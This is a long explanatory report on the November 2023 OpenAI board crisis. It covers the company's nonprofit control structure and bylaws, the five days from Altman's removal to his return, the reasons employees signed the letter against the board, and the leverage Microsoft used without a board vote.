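# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis: what it shows about employee and investor support for checks on a chief executive

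## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who could remove the chief executive?

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company removed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board took him back five days after removing him. A check on a chief executive is a power someone else holds to question, limit or remove that person. The episode is a test of such checks because the board had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but people with no formal power over the decision got it reversed.

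Altman had himself cited this check as a reason to trust the company, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quoted the remark after the crisis, along with the philosopher Toby Ord's view that the board had turned out to be unable to fire him. As a statement about the law, that is a little too strong, because the board had the power to fire Altman and used it, although it could not make the dismissal last.

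### The legal structure in 2023

OpenAI, Inc., at the top of the group, is a charity. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015, without stock and therefore without shareholders, to develop AI technology for the public benefit. By 2019 its leaders had realized that their research would need very large sums of money, so they created a for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company (Fortune, 2023). The subsidiary employed the staff and took outside investment, with a cap on each investor's return. Later investors had lower caps than the first ones, and any returns above a cap went to the nonprofit.

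By 2023 the group had added a holding company, Aestas, LLC, in which employees and outside investors held stakes. Aestas owned most of the capped-profit company, and Microsoft owned a minority stake. None of these stakes gave their holders control. Reporters at Fortune (2023) had seen a map of the corporate structure from late 2022, which showed the nonprofit with full governance rights over Aestas.

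Microsoft was the largest investor. The for-profit arm had raised $13 billion from it, according to another Fortune (2023) article from the week of the crisis. The nonprofit board did not have to give major investors any say in how it ran the company, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, so Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. An investor of that size would normally ask for a board seat and get one.

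The staff and investors had signed agreements that put the nonprofit's board in charge. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) has a notice on its first page that the duty to the nonprofit's mission comes before any obligation to generate a profit, and that the "Company may never make a profit." This structure stayed in place until the recapitalization of October 2025, which Taylor (2025), by then the board's chair, announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

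### The removal rule

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders, and its bylaws gave this power to the directors themselves. Each director was automatically a "member" of the corporation, and only members could elect or remove a director. Apart from the state officials who supervise charities, nobody outside the board had authority over it, and The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described it as answerable only to itself.

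The rule that mattered in November 2023 is in OpenAI's bylaws, which were filed with California's registry of charities and accompany its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause. They could do this by written consent, without a meeting, a vote or any prior notice, even to the director being removed. The consent needed as many signatures as the votes required to pass the motion with every member present, which meant four on a board of six.

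Dismissing a chief executive was legally different from removing a director, and harder to do by surprise. The board could dismiss officers without cause. Acting as a board, the directors could decide either at a meeting, which required at least 48 hours' notice to every director if called by phone or electronically, or in writing, which required every director's written agreement. Because Altman was a director, he would have received notice of the meeting, and a written decision would have needed his signature.

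Together, the two rules allow a way around this. Four members could sign a document removing Altman and his ally Greg Brockman from the board. Those four would then be the whole board, so their unanimous written consent would be enough to dismiss the chief executive immediately. This procedure is an inference from the text of the bylaws, because the directors did not describe the one they used when they announced the removal. It fits what happened, since both men lost their board seats that day with no real warning.

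At least one of the four thought secrecy was important. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of its founders, had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct and sent it only to the directors who did not work at the company. In a deposition on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he explained that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

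### How four directors came to be a majority

Three of the six directors ran the company: Altman, Sutskever, and Brockman, who was president of OpenAI and chairman of the board. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre.

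Newsday listed three directors who left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn founder and investor, who had co-founded another AI company; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who ran briefly for president. Nobody replaced them. The four directors who removed Altman were just enough for a majority on the remaining board of six, but would have been one vote short of the five needed on a board of nine.

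(Nine directors is also two more than the bylaws of 2016 permit, so the members must have amended that clause at some point, or ignored it. They could have changed other clauses too. The Economist, writing during the crisis, still relied on the 2016 text for the majority's power to add and remove directors.)

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, though he objected to the word "planning" because the idea had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the run of departures, which he said had happened for various reasons, produced one. He confirmed the year-long timescale at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

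The majority on a board this small could also have shifted the other way. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed asking her to leave with Altman and at one point supported the idea, though a month later he voted with her to remove Altman. If Toner had left before that vote, the three executives would have held three of the five remaining seats and could presumably have chosen new directors.

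### What the staff owned

OpenAI gave its employees profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. Each unit was a claim on future profits that the holder could sell only when the company allowed it.

The holding company's agreement gave the company tight control over such stakes. Under its standard terms, a quarter of each grant vested (became the holder's to keep) on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly portions over the next three years. Nobody could transfer an interest without the company's prior consent. The company could require people who no longer worked there to withdraw, which cancelled whatever had not yet vested. Those who withdrew also lost the vested part unless they signed a general release of legal claims against the company within 60 days.

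A stake of this kind is worth a lot on paper, but its holder gets no cash from it until someone arranges a sale. The sale is usually a tender offer, in which investors buy existing stakes at a set price. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for OpenAI stakes that valued the company at $86 billion. The board removed the chief executive before the offer closed, which put the offer at risk.

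Of the four directors who removed Altman, only Sutskever had a personal financial stake in the outcome. The three outside directors held no equity in OpenAI. Reuters reported that Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, although he testified in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing it.

### 17 to 22 November

The board voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Altman found out on a video call around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, with perhaps ten minutes' warning. Sutskever called Brockman within the half hour.

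In a public announcement soon after, OpenAI (2023) said that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive with immediate effect, and said that Brockman would give up the chairmanship but keep his job and report to her. Brockman quit within hours. By the evening, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) was relaying news of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

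Microsoft reacted calmly at first. It had received very little notice, but said in a statement reported that afternoon that it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). Other investors had not heard in advance, according to one who spoke anonymously to Fortune. At OpenAI, Sutskever defended the decision at a meeting of all staff. He later testified that he had not expected the employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

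By Saturday 18 November the board was already discussing Altman's return. Over the weekend the company told staff, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), that the removal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a "breakdown in communications". The statement added little to the original announcement. At one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit if they did neither. According to press reports that Saturday, the board agreed in principle to step down and let Altman return, but then let a deadline pass.

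During the same weekend, the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever, who was on the call with Anthropic, said in his deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever said at the trial that he had stayed off the internet that weekend and missed much of what was going on, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

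On **Sunday 19 November** Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, as mediator. Murati, the board's interim chief executive, was by now working to bring both men back. The directors replaced her that evening. After two other candidates had reportedly turned them down, they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

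On **Monday 20 November**, two events brought down the board. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and OpenAI's staff published a letter (the employees' letter) threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Hundreds had signed by the end of the day, and eventually 745 of about 770 employees did.

Sutskever was among the signatories. He apologized publicly for his part in the board's actions, and at the trial he called his change of side a "Hail Mary" to keep the company from destruction. Under the bylaws, the other directors could still outvote him. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made up a majority.

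The board could not rely on the new chief executive's support either. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November in California. It was already Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast, so accounts differ on the date. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman returned to the company, but neither regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Shear, after two days in the job, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" by the result. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new three-person board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

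## Why did almost every employee sign the letter against the board?

Employees put the letter together on the night of Sunday 19 November, after the board told staff that Altman would not return. Some employees stayed up all night debating what to do, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and many were frustrated at how little they had heard about why he was dismissed. By the end of Monday, more than nine in ten had signed.

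There are five main explanations for why almost every employee signed: the staff had a lot of money at stake, the board had not explained itself, many people were loyal to Altman, many feared that OpenAI would collapse without him, and some felt under pressure to sign. An employee could easily have had several of these reasons, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

### What the letter said

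The signatories told the directors that the way the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director had "undermined our mission and company" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). They added that the directors' conduct showed they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI.

Much of the letter told the executives' side of the weekend. It said that OpenAI's leaders had listened to the board's concerns and tried to cooperate (summarized by VentureBeat). It also said that the directors had never given them written evidence for the claims against Altman, and that the leaders came to believe the board was "negotiating in bad faith" (text in Askhoma's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*). The leaders had then proposed that the directors resign in favour of "a qualified board", which they considered "the most stabilizing path forward"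 (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Instead, within two days of dismissing Altman, the directors replaced Murati too.

The signatories also accused the board of telling the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something like this, and remembered her putting it even more directly. The executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner disagreed. Her answer was a defensible reading of the charity's legal duties, since the nonprofit existed to serve a public purpose and the company was only a means to it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely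 'No'". Employees who had never seen the evidence against Altman must have been alarmed that a director would say this.

The letter ended with the threat and the demands. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduced the wording, which is less definite than most summaries of it. The signatories "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of jobs. In the next breath they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their conditions. All the current directors had to resign, after appointing two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman had to get their jobs back. (Hurd was one of the three directors who had left earlier in 2023.)

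The letter did not ask for an investigation or say what power the new directors should have over Altman. Its signatories did not get everything they asked for, since Hurd did not return and D'Angelo kept his seat, but they did not resign en masse. This suggests that most of them cared mainly about Altman's return, or at least that few were ready to leave over the other demands.

### How many people signed

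VentureBeat reported that about 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter before 6 a.m. on Monday. The journalist Kara Swisher, who posted a copy of the letter, gave the figure as 505 of 700. Her count of signatures is probably right, but her staff total is probably a slip, because nearly every other report put it at about 770. With that total, roughly two thirds of the company had signed before normal working hours.

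The number of signatures kept rising through the day. Vance, Ludlow and Savov reported about 600 in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. Engadget updated its article at 2:33 p.m. Eastern time to say that more than 700 had signed, and Askhoma reported 738 as of 5:10 p.m.

Several final figures are in circulation:

- 738 of about 770, from late Monday afternoon
- 743 of 778
- 745 of about 770, the figure that later accounts most often repeat
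- 747 of about 770, which The Irish Times gave for the end of Monday

The counts most likely differ because the letter stayed open and people counted at different times. The figure of 778 looks like an exact headcount and 770 like a rounded one, though nobody seems to have explained the gap. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725" on Tuesday, which is consistent with all the higher numbers. The Verge Today (2026) reported "more than 750" during the trial two and a half years later. That figure could include late signatures or be loosely rounded.

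The four figures in the list differ little. They all come to between 95 and 97 per cent of the staff, and leave between 23 and 35 people who did not sign. Some of those people may have been on leave or out of reach, so the number who refused was probably smaller.

Sutskever did not expect the staff to react so strongly. Keach Hagey, a journalist who published a biography of Altman in 2025, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that year that Sutskever was "astounded" because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever corrected this in his deposition, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Asked why, he said only, "That's what I thought." As a founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, he should have been in a good position to judge. Either he badly misread his colleagues, or they did not feel very strongly on Friday morning and something changed over the weekend.

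### Money

Employees had a financial motive to sign. When the board dismissed Altman, many of them expected to be paid within a few weeks through Thrive Capital's tender offer, which would let them turn some of their profit participation units into cash. Fortune (2023) reported the following Monday that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December, that the buyers had not yet wired the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman came back.

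How much an ordinary employee stood to lose is less certain. The most specific figures come from Business Insider's reporting in December 2023. According to a summary by Best of AI, base salaries typically started at $300,000 and equity packages were worth about $2 million over four years. If so, a typical package was worth $500,000 a year on paper, and more than 60 per cent of the pay of an employee on a $300,000 salary depended on the value of the units. People who had joined early, when OpenAI was worth far less, may well have held much more.

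The same reporting gives the best evidence that money affected how employees saw the letter. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but some of them doubted that it would. Several current and former employees said that they had never wanted to work there, and one former employee called the threat a bluff, according to Wccftech. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) listed their reasons, which included Microsoft's slower and more bureaucratic culture as well as the loss of a chance to cash in at the new valuation. (All three outlets were passing on Business Insider's interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence and not three.)

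If employees were bluffing, money explains the letter better than it first appears to. Leaving for Microsoft would have been a poor way to protect their units, because the tender offer would have collapsed and the units might have become worthless. Fortune pointed out at the time that employees had a lot to lose in that scenario too. But threatening to leave risked little, and if the threat worked, Altman would return and the sale could go ahead. It did work, and Thrive went on with the offer.

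This explanation has some problems, though. Because nothing vested in the first year, anyone who had joined after November 2022 probably had nothing to sell yet. OpenAI was growing so fast that there must have been many such employees. They could still have worried about the future value of their grants, but they were not expecting money from a sale in December. If only the tender offer had mattered, more of them would probably have declined to sign.

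Sutskever is a difficult case too. He signed the letter, and his stake must already have been very large in 2023, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing it. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. His vote to dismiss the chief executive in the middle of a share sale could support his testimony, since someone anxious about his equity would be unlikely to vote that way. But he had not expected the staff to react, so he may not have thought he was risking anything.

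### The missing explanation

The employees complained most explicitly about the board's silence. Fung, reporting for CNN, identified the lack of sufficient evidence that Altman had misled the directors as one of the letter's main charges. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* observed that the directors had not explained themselves even inside the company. In a statement on Sunday, which The Verge Today quoted from the trial evidence, the directors stood by their decision and wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The statement was slightly fuller than what they had said on Friday but still contained no examples.

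An undecided employee therefore had very little information on Sunday night. The company had ruled out malfeasance and safety problems, and the executives said they had asked for evidence and not received it. Anyone inclined to support the board would have had trouble explaining why, especially to angry colleagues.

The board did have a case. Sutskever's memo included many screenshots of messages, and he testified that most or all of them had come from Murati. The directors may have stayed silent partly because publishing their evidence, or even describing it in detail, would probably have exposed Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, as its main source. This is a guess, which the directors have not confirmed.

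It also shows that this explanation does not account for Murati and Sutskever. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and Sutskever had written it up. Both therefore knew what the board had against Altman, but they signed a letter that complained of not knowing. Murati had also texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", which may mean she had already refused to back the board's Sunday statement.

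The signatures of Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever may have led the other 740 or so signatories to read more into the board's failure to explain the firing. An employee who saw that Sutskever, the chief scientist, had changed sides could reasonably conclude that the case against Altman was weak, although Sutskever has never said that he signed because he thought so.

The employees' demands do not quite fit the complaint either. People whose main grievance is a lack of explanation would usually ask for one, or for an independent inquiry. The signatories wanted the directors gone and Altman back, whatever the evidence showed. By Monday they may no longer have trusted the directors to explain anything honestly. They may also have wanted Altman back for other reasons, and cited the board's silence because it was a complaint everyone could agree on.

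### Loyalty to Altman

Employees publicly supported Altman well before the letter. On Saturday night most of them, including Murati, backed him online in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". On Monday morning several staff members posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people". That sentence does not mention Altman and could just as well express loyalty to colleagues.

Employees who gave something up are better evidence of how much staff cared than those who posted a heart or a slogan, which required no sacrifice. Brockman and the three researchers who resigned on the Friday had no offer from Microsoft yet, and could not know that hundreds of others would threaten to follow. Even if the "dozens" who announced their resignations on Sunday night numbered 90, they were about 12 per cent of the staff. This gives a rough lower limit for the number of people who cared enough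 to leave, or at least to say publicly that they were leaving, before they knew most of their colleagues would threaten to do the same. Others may have felt just as strongly but waited to see what happened.

Altman's side encouraged some of this support. In a video deposition played to the jury in May 2026, Tasha McCauley said that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She was repeating what others had told the board, so her testimony is not direct evidence of what was said on the calls, but it would have been odd if the two men had not been calling people. Altman reportedly also had a communications consultant, Chris Lehane, who helped him over the weekend and encouraged him to be active on social media. The directors made hardly any public case for their decision.

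Some of the people who worked most closely with Altman had serious complaints about him. Sutskever's memo described "a consistent pattern of lying" and accused him of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever still signed the letter, and ordinary loyalty cannot be why. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour, which included Altman's resistance to oversight. Altman may have been more popular with people who saw less of him, as is common enough with chief executives, but no survey of OpenAI's staff settles the question.

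The employees in Business Insider's account dreaded following Altman to Microsoft. If they had been loyal to him personally, moving to a well-funded laboratory with matching pay should have been acceptable, and perhaps even attractive. But these employees wanted to keep Altman at OpenAI, along with their colleagues and their units.

### Fear that OpenAI would fall apart

Two signatories have explained under oath why they signed, and both said they were worried that OpenAI would fall apart. Sutskever testified at the trial that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate",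 according to a trial report carried by Sarkariforms.

Campbell had joined for the mission and was the kind of employee who might have sided with the board. Yet she signed the letter demanding that the directors resign, and after Altman's reinstatement she was concerned that their replacements lacked their safety experience. She could not choose on Monday to keep both the old board and a healthy OpenAI. She saw the choice as between OpenAI with Altman and most of the same people at Microsoft with Altman, where no nonprofit would have any say over him.

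An employee who completely distrusted Altman could follow this reasoning, and so could one who cared only about the value of their units. Both would have predicted that OpenAI could not survive without Altman because too many people would leave, though the first worried about the mission and the second about the money. Fear of collapse and the financial motive are therefore very difficult to separate, and many employees probably did not separate them in their own minds.

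The prediction was reasonable, given how many senior people had already left by Sunday night. However, the main danger was the threatened mass departure. Each signature made that departure look more likely, so the letter was the largest cause of the crisis, even though it was also partly a response to it.

The testimony from 2026 also calls for caution. Campbell and Sutskever were describing decisions made two and a half years earlier, and both had since left OpenAI. Sutskever had to explain why he voted to dismiss Altman and then signed a letter demanding his return. Campbell, a witness for Musk's side, had to explain why a critic of the company had once supported its chief executive. The answer "I was trying to save it" makes both of them look consistent. It may well be true, and it fits what Sutskever wrote at the time, when he promised to do everything he could to "reunite the company".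 But both testified because their positions were unusual, so their reasons can't be assumed to apply to all 745 signatories.

### Pressure to sign

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. As a director, she could have heard this from employees, but she had also lost her seat because of the letter and had an obvious reason to claim that people signed it out of fear.

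Business Insider's interviews offer some independent support for the claim that employees felt pressure to sign. According to Best of AI's summary of the article, "many" did, while Wccftech's version is vaguer about how many. The pressure in these accounts came largely from colleagues and could have arisen without threats. According to VentureBeat, the first twelve names on the letter were those of senior people, so a junior researcher would have seen what some of the most powerful people in the company wanted. If Altman returned, everyone would also be able to see who had not signed.

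The company's power over employees' units also gave them a practical reason to stay on good terms with it. Altman later posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity (Fortune, 2024), but an employee in November 2023 could not have been sure of that.

The best-known employee who did not sign is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI systems under human control. According to *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter by thezvi that summarized Aschenbrenner's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that the directors should resign but refused to sign because the letter did not ask for an independent new board.

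OpenAI later fired him. He said that before it did, a lawyer asked him, among other things, whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been "up to during the OpenAI board events". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quoted this account and noted that he was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter.

If the lawyer did ask this, somebody at OpenAI still cared months later about what employees had done that weekend, which is roughly what a nervous colleague might have feared. But it is far from proof that OpenAI dismissed him for not signing. He had also raised security concerns with the board, and there was a dispute about a document he had shared, which he said contained only public information. All of this is his side of the story, as thezvi stressed, adding that OpenAI had not responded after more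 than a week. Other people who had not signed also left the company, but so did Sutskever and Campbell, who had signed.

The main difficulty with pressure as an explanation is timing. Before dawn on Monday, nobody could be certain that Altman would win. The board had just rejected him for a second time and appointed a new chief executive, and The Irish Times reported that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would quit. The first few hundred people to sign were threatening directors who were still legally in charge, so anyone who was only afraid of being punished had some reason to wait. By Monday afternoon the letter had 700 names, and not signing had become much riskier. Pressure therefore seems to explain the last 200 signatures better than the first 500, although employees who expected Altman to return, or whose managers had signed, could have felt it from the beginning.

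### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for stating publicly a preference that differs from one's private one, because of social or career pressure. In his account, a person deciding what to say in public weighs three things: how the statement might affect the outcome, how other people will reward or punish it, and how uncomfortable it is to say something one does not believe. A simple version for the OpenAI letter would be that an employee signs if

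*q × b + r + e > 0*

where *b* is how much the employee would gain, by his or her own standards, if Altman came back, and *q* is the chance that this one signature will make the difference. The term *r* is the approval that signing brings from colleagues and managers, plus the disapproval it avoids. The term *e* is positive for people who agree with the letter and are glad to say so, and negative for people who dislike putting their name to something they disagree with.

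With about 770 employees, *q* is very small for any one of them, except perhaps for someone as prominent as Sutskever, so even a large *b* hardly affects the decision. An employee with $2 million at stake had a strong reason to hope that the letter would succeed, but not much reason to think that success depended on his or her signature. Money and fear of collapse are good explanations of why employees *wanted* Altman back, but each decision to sign probably depended more on *r* and *e*, that is, on what colleagues would think and whether the employee agreed with the letter. Since signing took a few seconds and committed nobody to anything enforceable, a weak reason either way would have been enough to settle the decision.

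The list of names shows who signed, but not why. A letter with 745 names could come from a company where 95 per cent of the staff sincerely want the chief executive back, or from one where 55 per cent do and nearly all the others sign to avoid trouble. The directors would face the same threat in either case, but what employees think of checks on a chief executive would be very different.

Even a sincere signature is hard to interpret, because the letter combined several demands. An employee who wanted the directors to resign but also wanted a strong, independent board to replace them could only sign the whole letter or not sign it. Aschenbrenner did not sign. Others with the same opinion may have signed, and readers could not identify them from the list of names.

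Campbell did not falsify her preference about what should happen next, since she did want Altman to return, given the alternatives she saw. But her signature was not a vote of confidence in him. The clearest example of preference falsification would be an employee who wanted the board to hold out and signed anyway. Neither Campbell nor Sutskever described doing this, and the people who told Business Insider about pressure did so anonymously. This could be because such employees wanted to protect their careers in the industry, or because there were very few of them.

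An anonymous poll on Sunday would have been the most useful evidence. A log of who signed at what time would also help, particularly if it could be compared with people's vested units and with when their managers signed. Without these, the evidence is fragmentary. When the total stood at about 700, someone checked the signatures against an OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Nine of the people who wrote it were still at the company, and five of them had signed, compared with about 90 per cent of all staff. That might mean that safety-minded researchers were more reluctant to sign, but this is one small group that somebody picked out after the fact, and some of the other four may have signed later.

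Sutskever's forecast is also only partial evidence. If he was right that most employees did not feel strongly about Altman before the dismissal, then much of Monday's near-unanimity came from what happened over the weekend, when employees saw the board's silence, the resignations, the risk to the share sale and everyone else signing. If he was wrong, the support already existed and he had missed it. He had been discussing Altman's removal in secret with three people who did not work at the company, so he could not ask many of his colleagues what they thought.

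## What did Microsoft and the other investors do without a vote on the board?

OpenAI's employees could threaten to move to Microsoft because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. That promise was probably the most effective thing any investor did during the crisis. Investors could not elect or remove directors, but OpenAI needed their money and computers, and its employees were waiting to sell their units to some of the investors. Investors could also criticize the board in public, suggest new directors and threaten to sue.

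Much of the evidence about Microsoft comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was a co-defendant accused of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity. Nadella, who testified on 11 May 2026, had a reason to understate Microsoft's influence, and Musk's lawyers had a reason to overstate it. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle which side was right about Microsoft.

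### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) bases the $92 billion figure on planning documents from early 2023. That return would have been about seven times Microsoft's total investment.

The figure was a contractual target that Microsoft could reach only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported that the target was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. An expert witness for Musk calculated that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay all its investors what the agreement promised them. When Musk's lawyer remarked on how good the terms were, Nadella told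 him he should also write down "zero" or "negative".

Microsoft also sold OpenAI cloud services, took a share of its profits and had a licence to build products on its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). In recorded testimony, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, put the revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion. But Microsoft had become dependent on a company it did not control. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’* reported that Nadella complained to his chief financial officer in 2022 that Microsoft was "a very thin layer on top of Nvidia", the chipmaker, while OpenAI had all the intellectual property.

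Microsoft did have one formal power, an effective veto over some major decisions. The technology news site GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found a June 2019 OpenAI memo about "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Investors' votes on these counted in proportion to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

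Microsoft still had these rights at the 2025 recapitalization, so it could probably have blocked the merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed during the crisis weekend, but not the dismissal of a chief executive. Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board.

### Money and computing capacity

On the afternoon of the dismissal, Microsoft's executives reportedly agreed on a plan. They would first support Murati and ask the board to reconsider, or at least to explain itself. If that failed, they would use Microsoft's leverage, including several billion dollars it had pledged to OpenAI but not yet paid, to bring Altman back and change the board. As a last resort, they would hire Altman and his best colleagues.

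Computing capacity potentially gave Microsoft even more leverage. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines, and its chief financial officer has since written that it relied on a single provider then. If Microsoft had cut off the supply, ChatGPT would have stopped working. But GeekWire's account of the documents includes no such threat, and Microsoft had good reason not to make one. Its own new products used OpenAI's models, so a cutoff would also have hurt its own customers.

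Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow," Microsoft would still have all the intellectual property rights and "all the capability". He added, "We are below them, above them, around them." In court he said he had been trying to reassure customers that they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. That is believable, since customers were worried, but the directors could also have understood his remarks as a warning that Microsoft would manage without them.

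### The subsidiary

Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman it was removing him. At 7:42 the next morning Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that the legal work was complete for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and that Microsoft would file the papers as soon as the state registry opened on Monday. Smith added that Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk" (okay).

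All this took about 32 hours. The subsidiary did not yet exist that weekend, though some reports of the trial say that Microsoft had already established it. This hardly mattered for Altman, because from Saturday evening he was negotiating with the board knowing that he could take his colleagues to Microsoft if the talks failed. The public learned of this option just before midnight on Sunday, when Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

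Hiring the whole OpenAI team would have cost about $25 billion. Reports differ on who made this estimate. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) credited it to "one of the co-founders", while The American Bazaar credited it to Microsoft. GeekWire is the best source, because it worked from the deposition transcripts. It reported that Microsoft had calculated the cost itself and that Nadella confirmed the figure in his deposition. (Gulf News also presented the $92 billion as what Microsoft's investment had come to be worth, so its article is a weaker guide to the numbers.)

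The money was meant to match employees' pay and their unvested equity. Divided equally among 770 people, it comes to about $32 million each, far more than the $2 million equity package that Business Insider described as typical. Founders and early employees with very large stakes could have raised the average. The estimate may also have included units that had already vested, since Gulf News described a plan to acquire the stakes of everyone who moved. Either way, Microsoft was considering spending almost twice as much on OpenAI's staff as it had invested in OpenAI since 2019.

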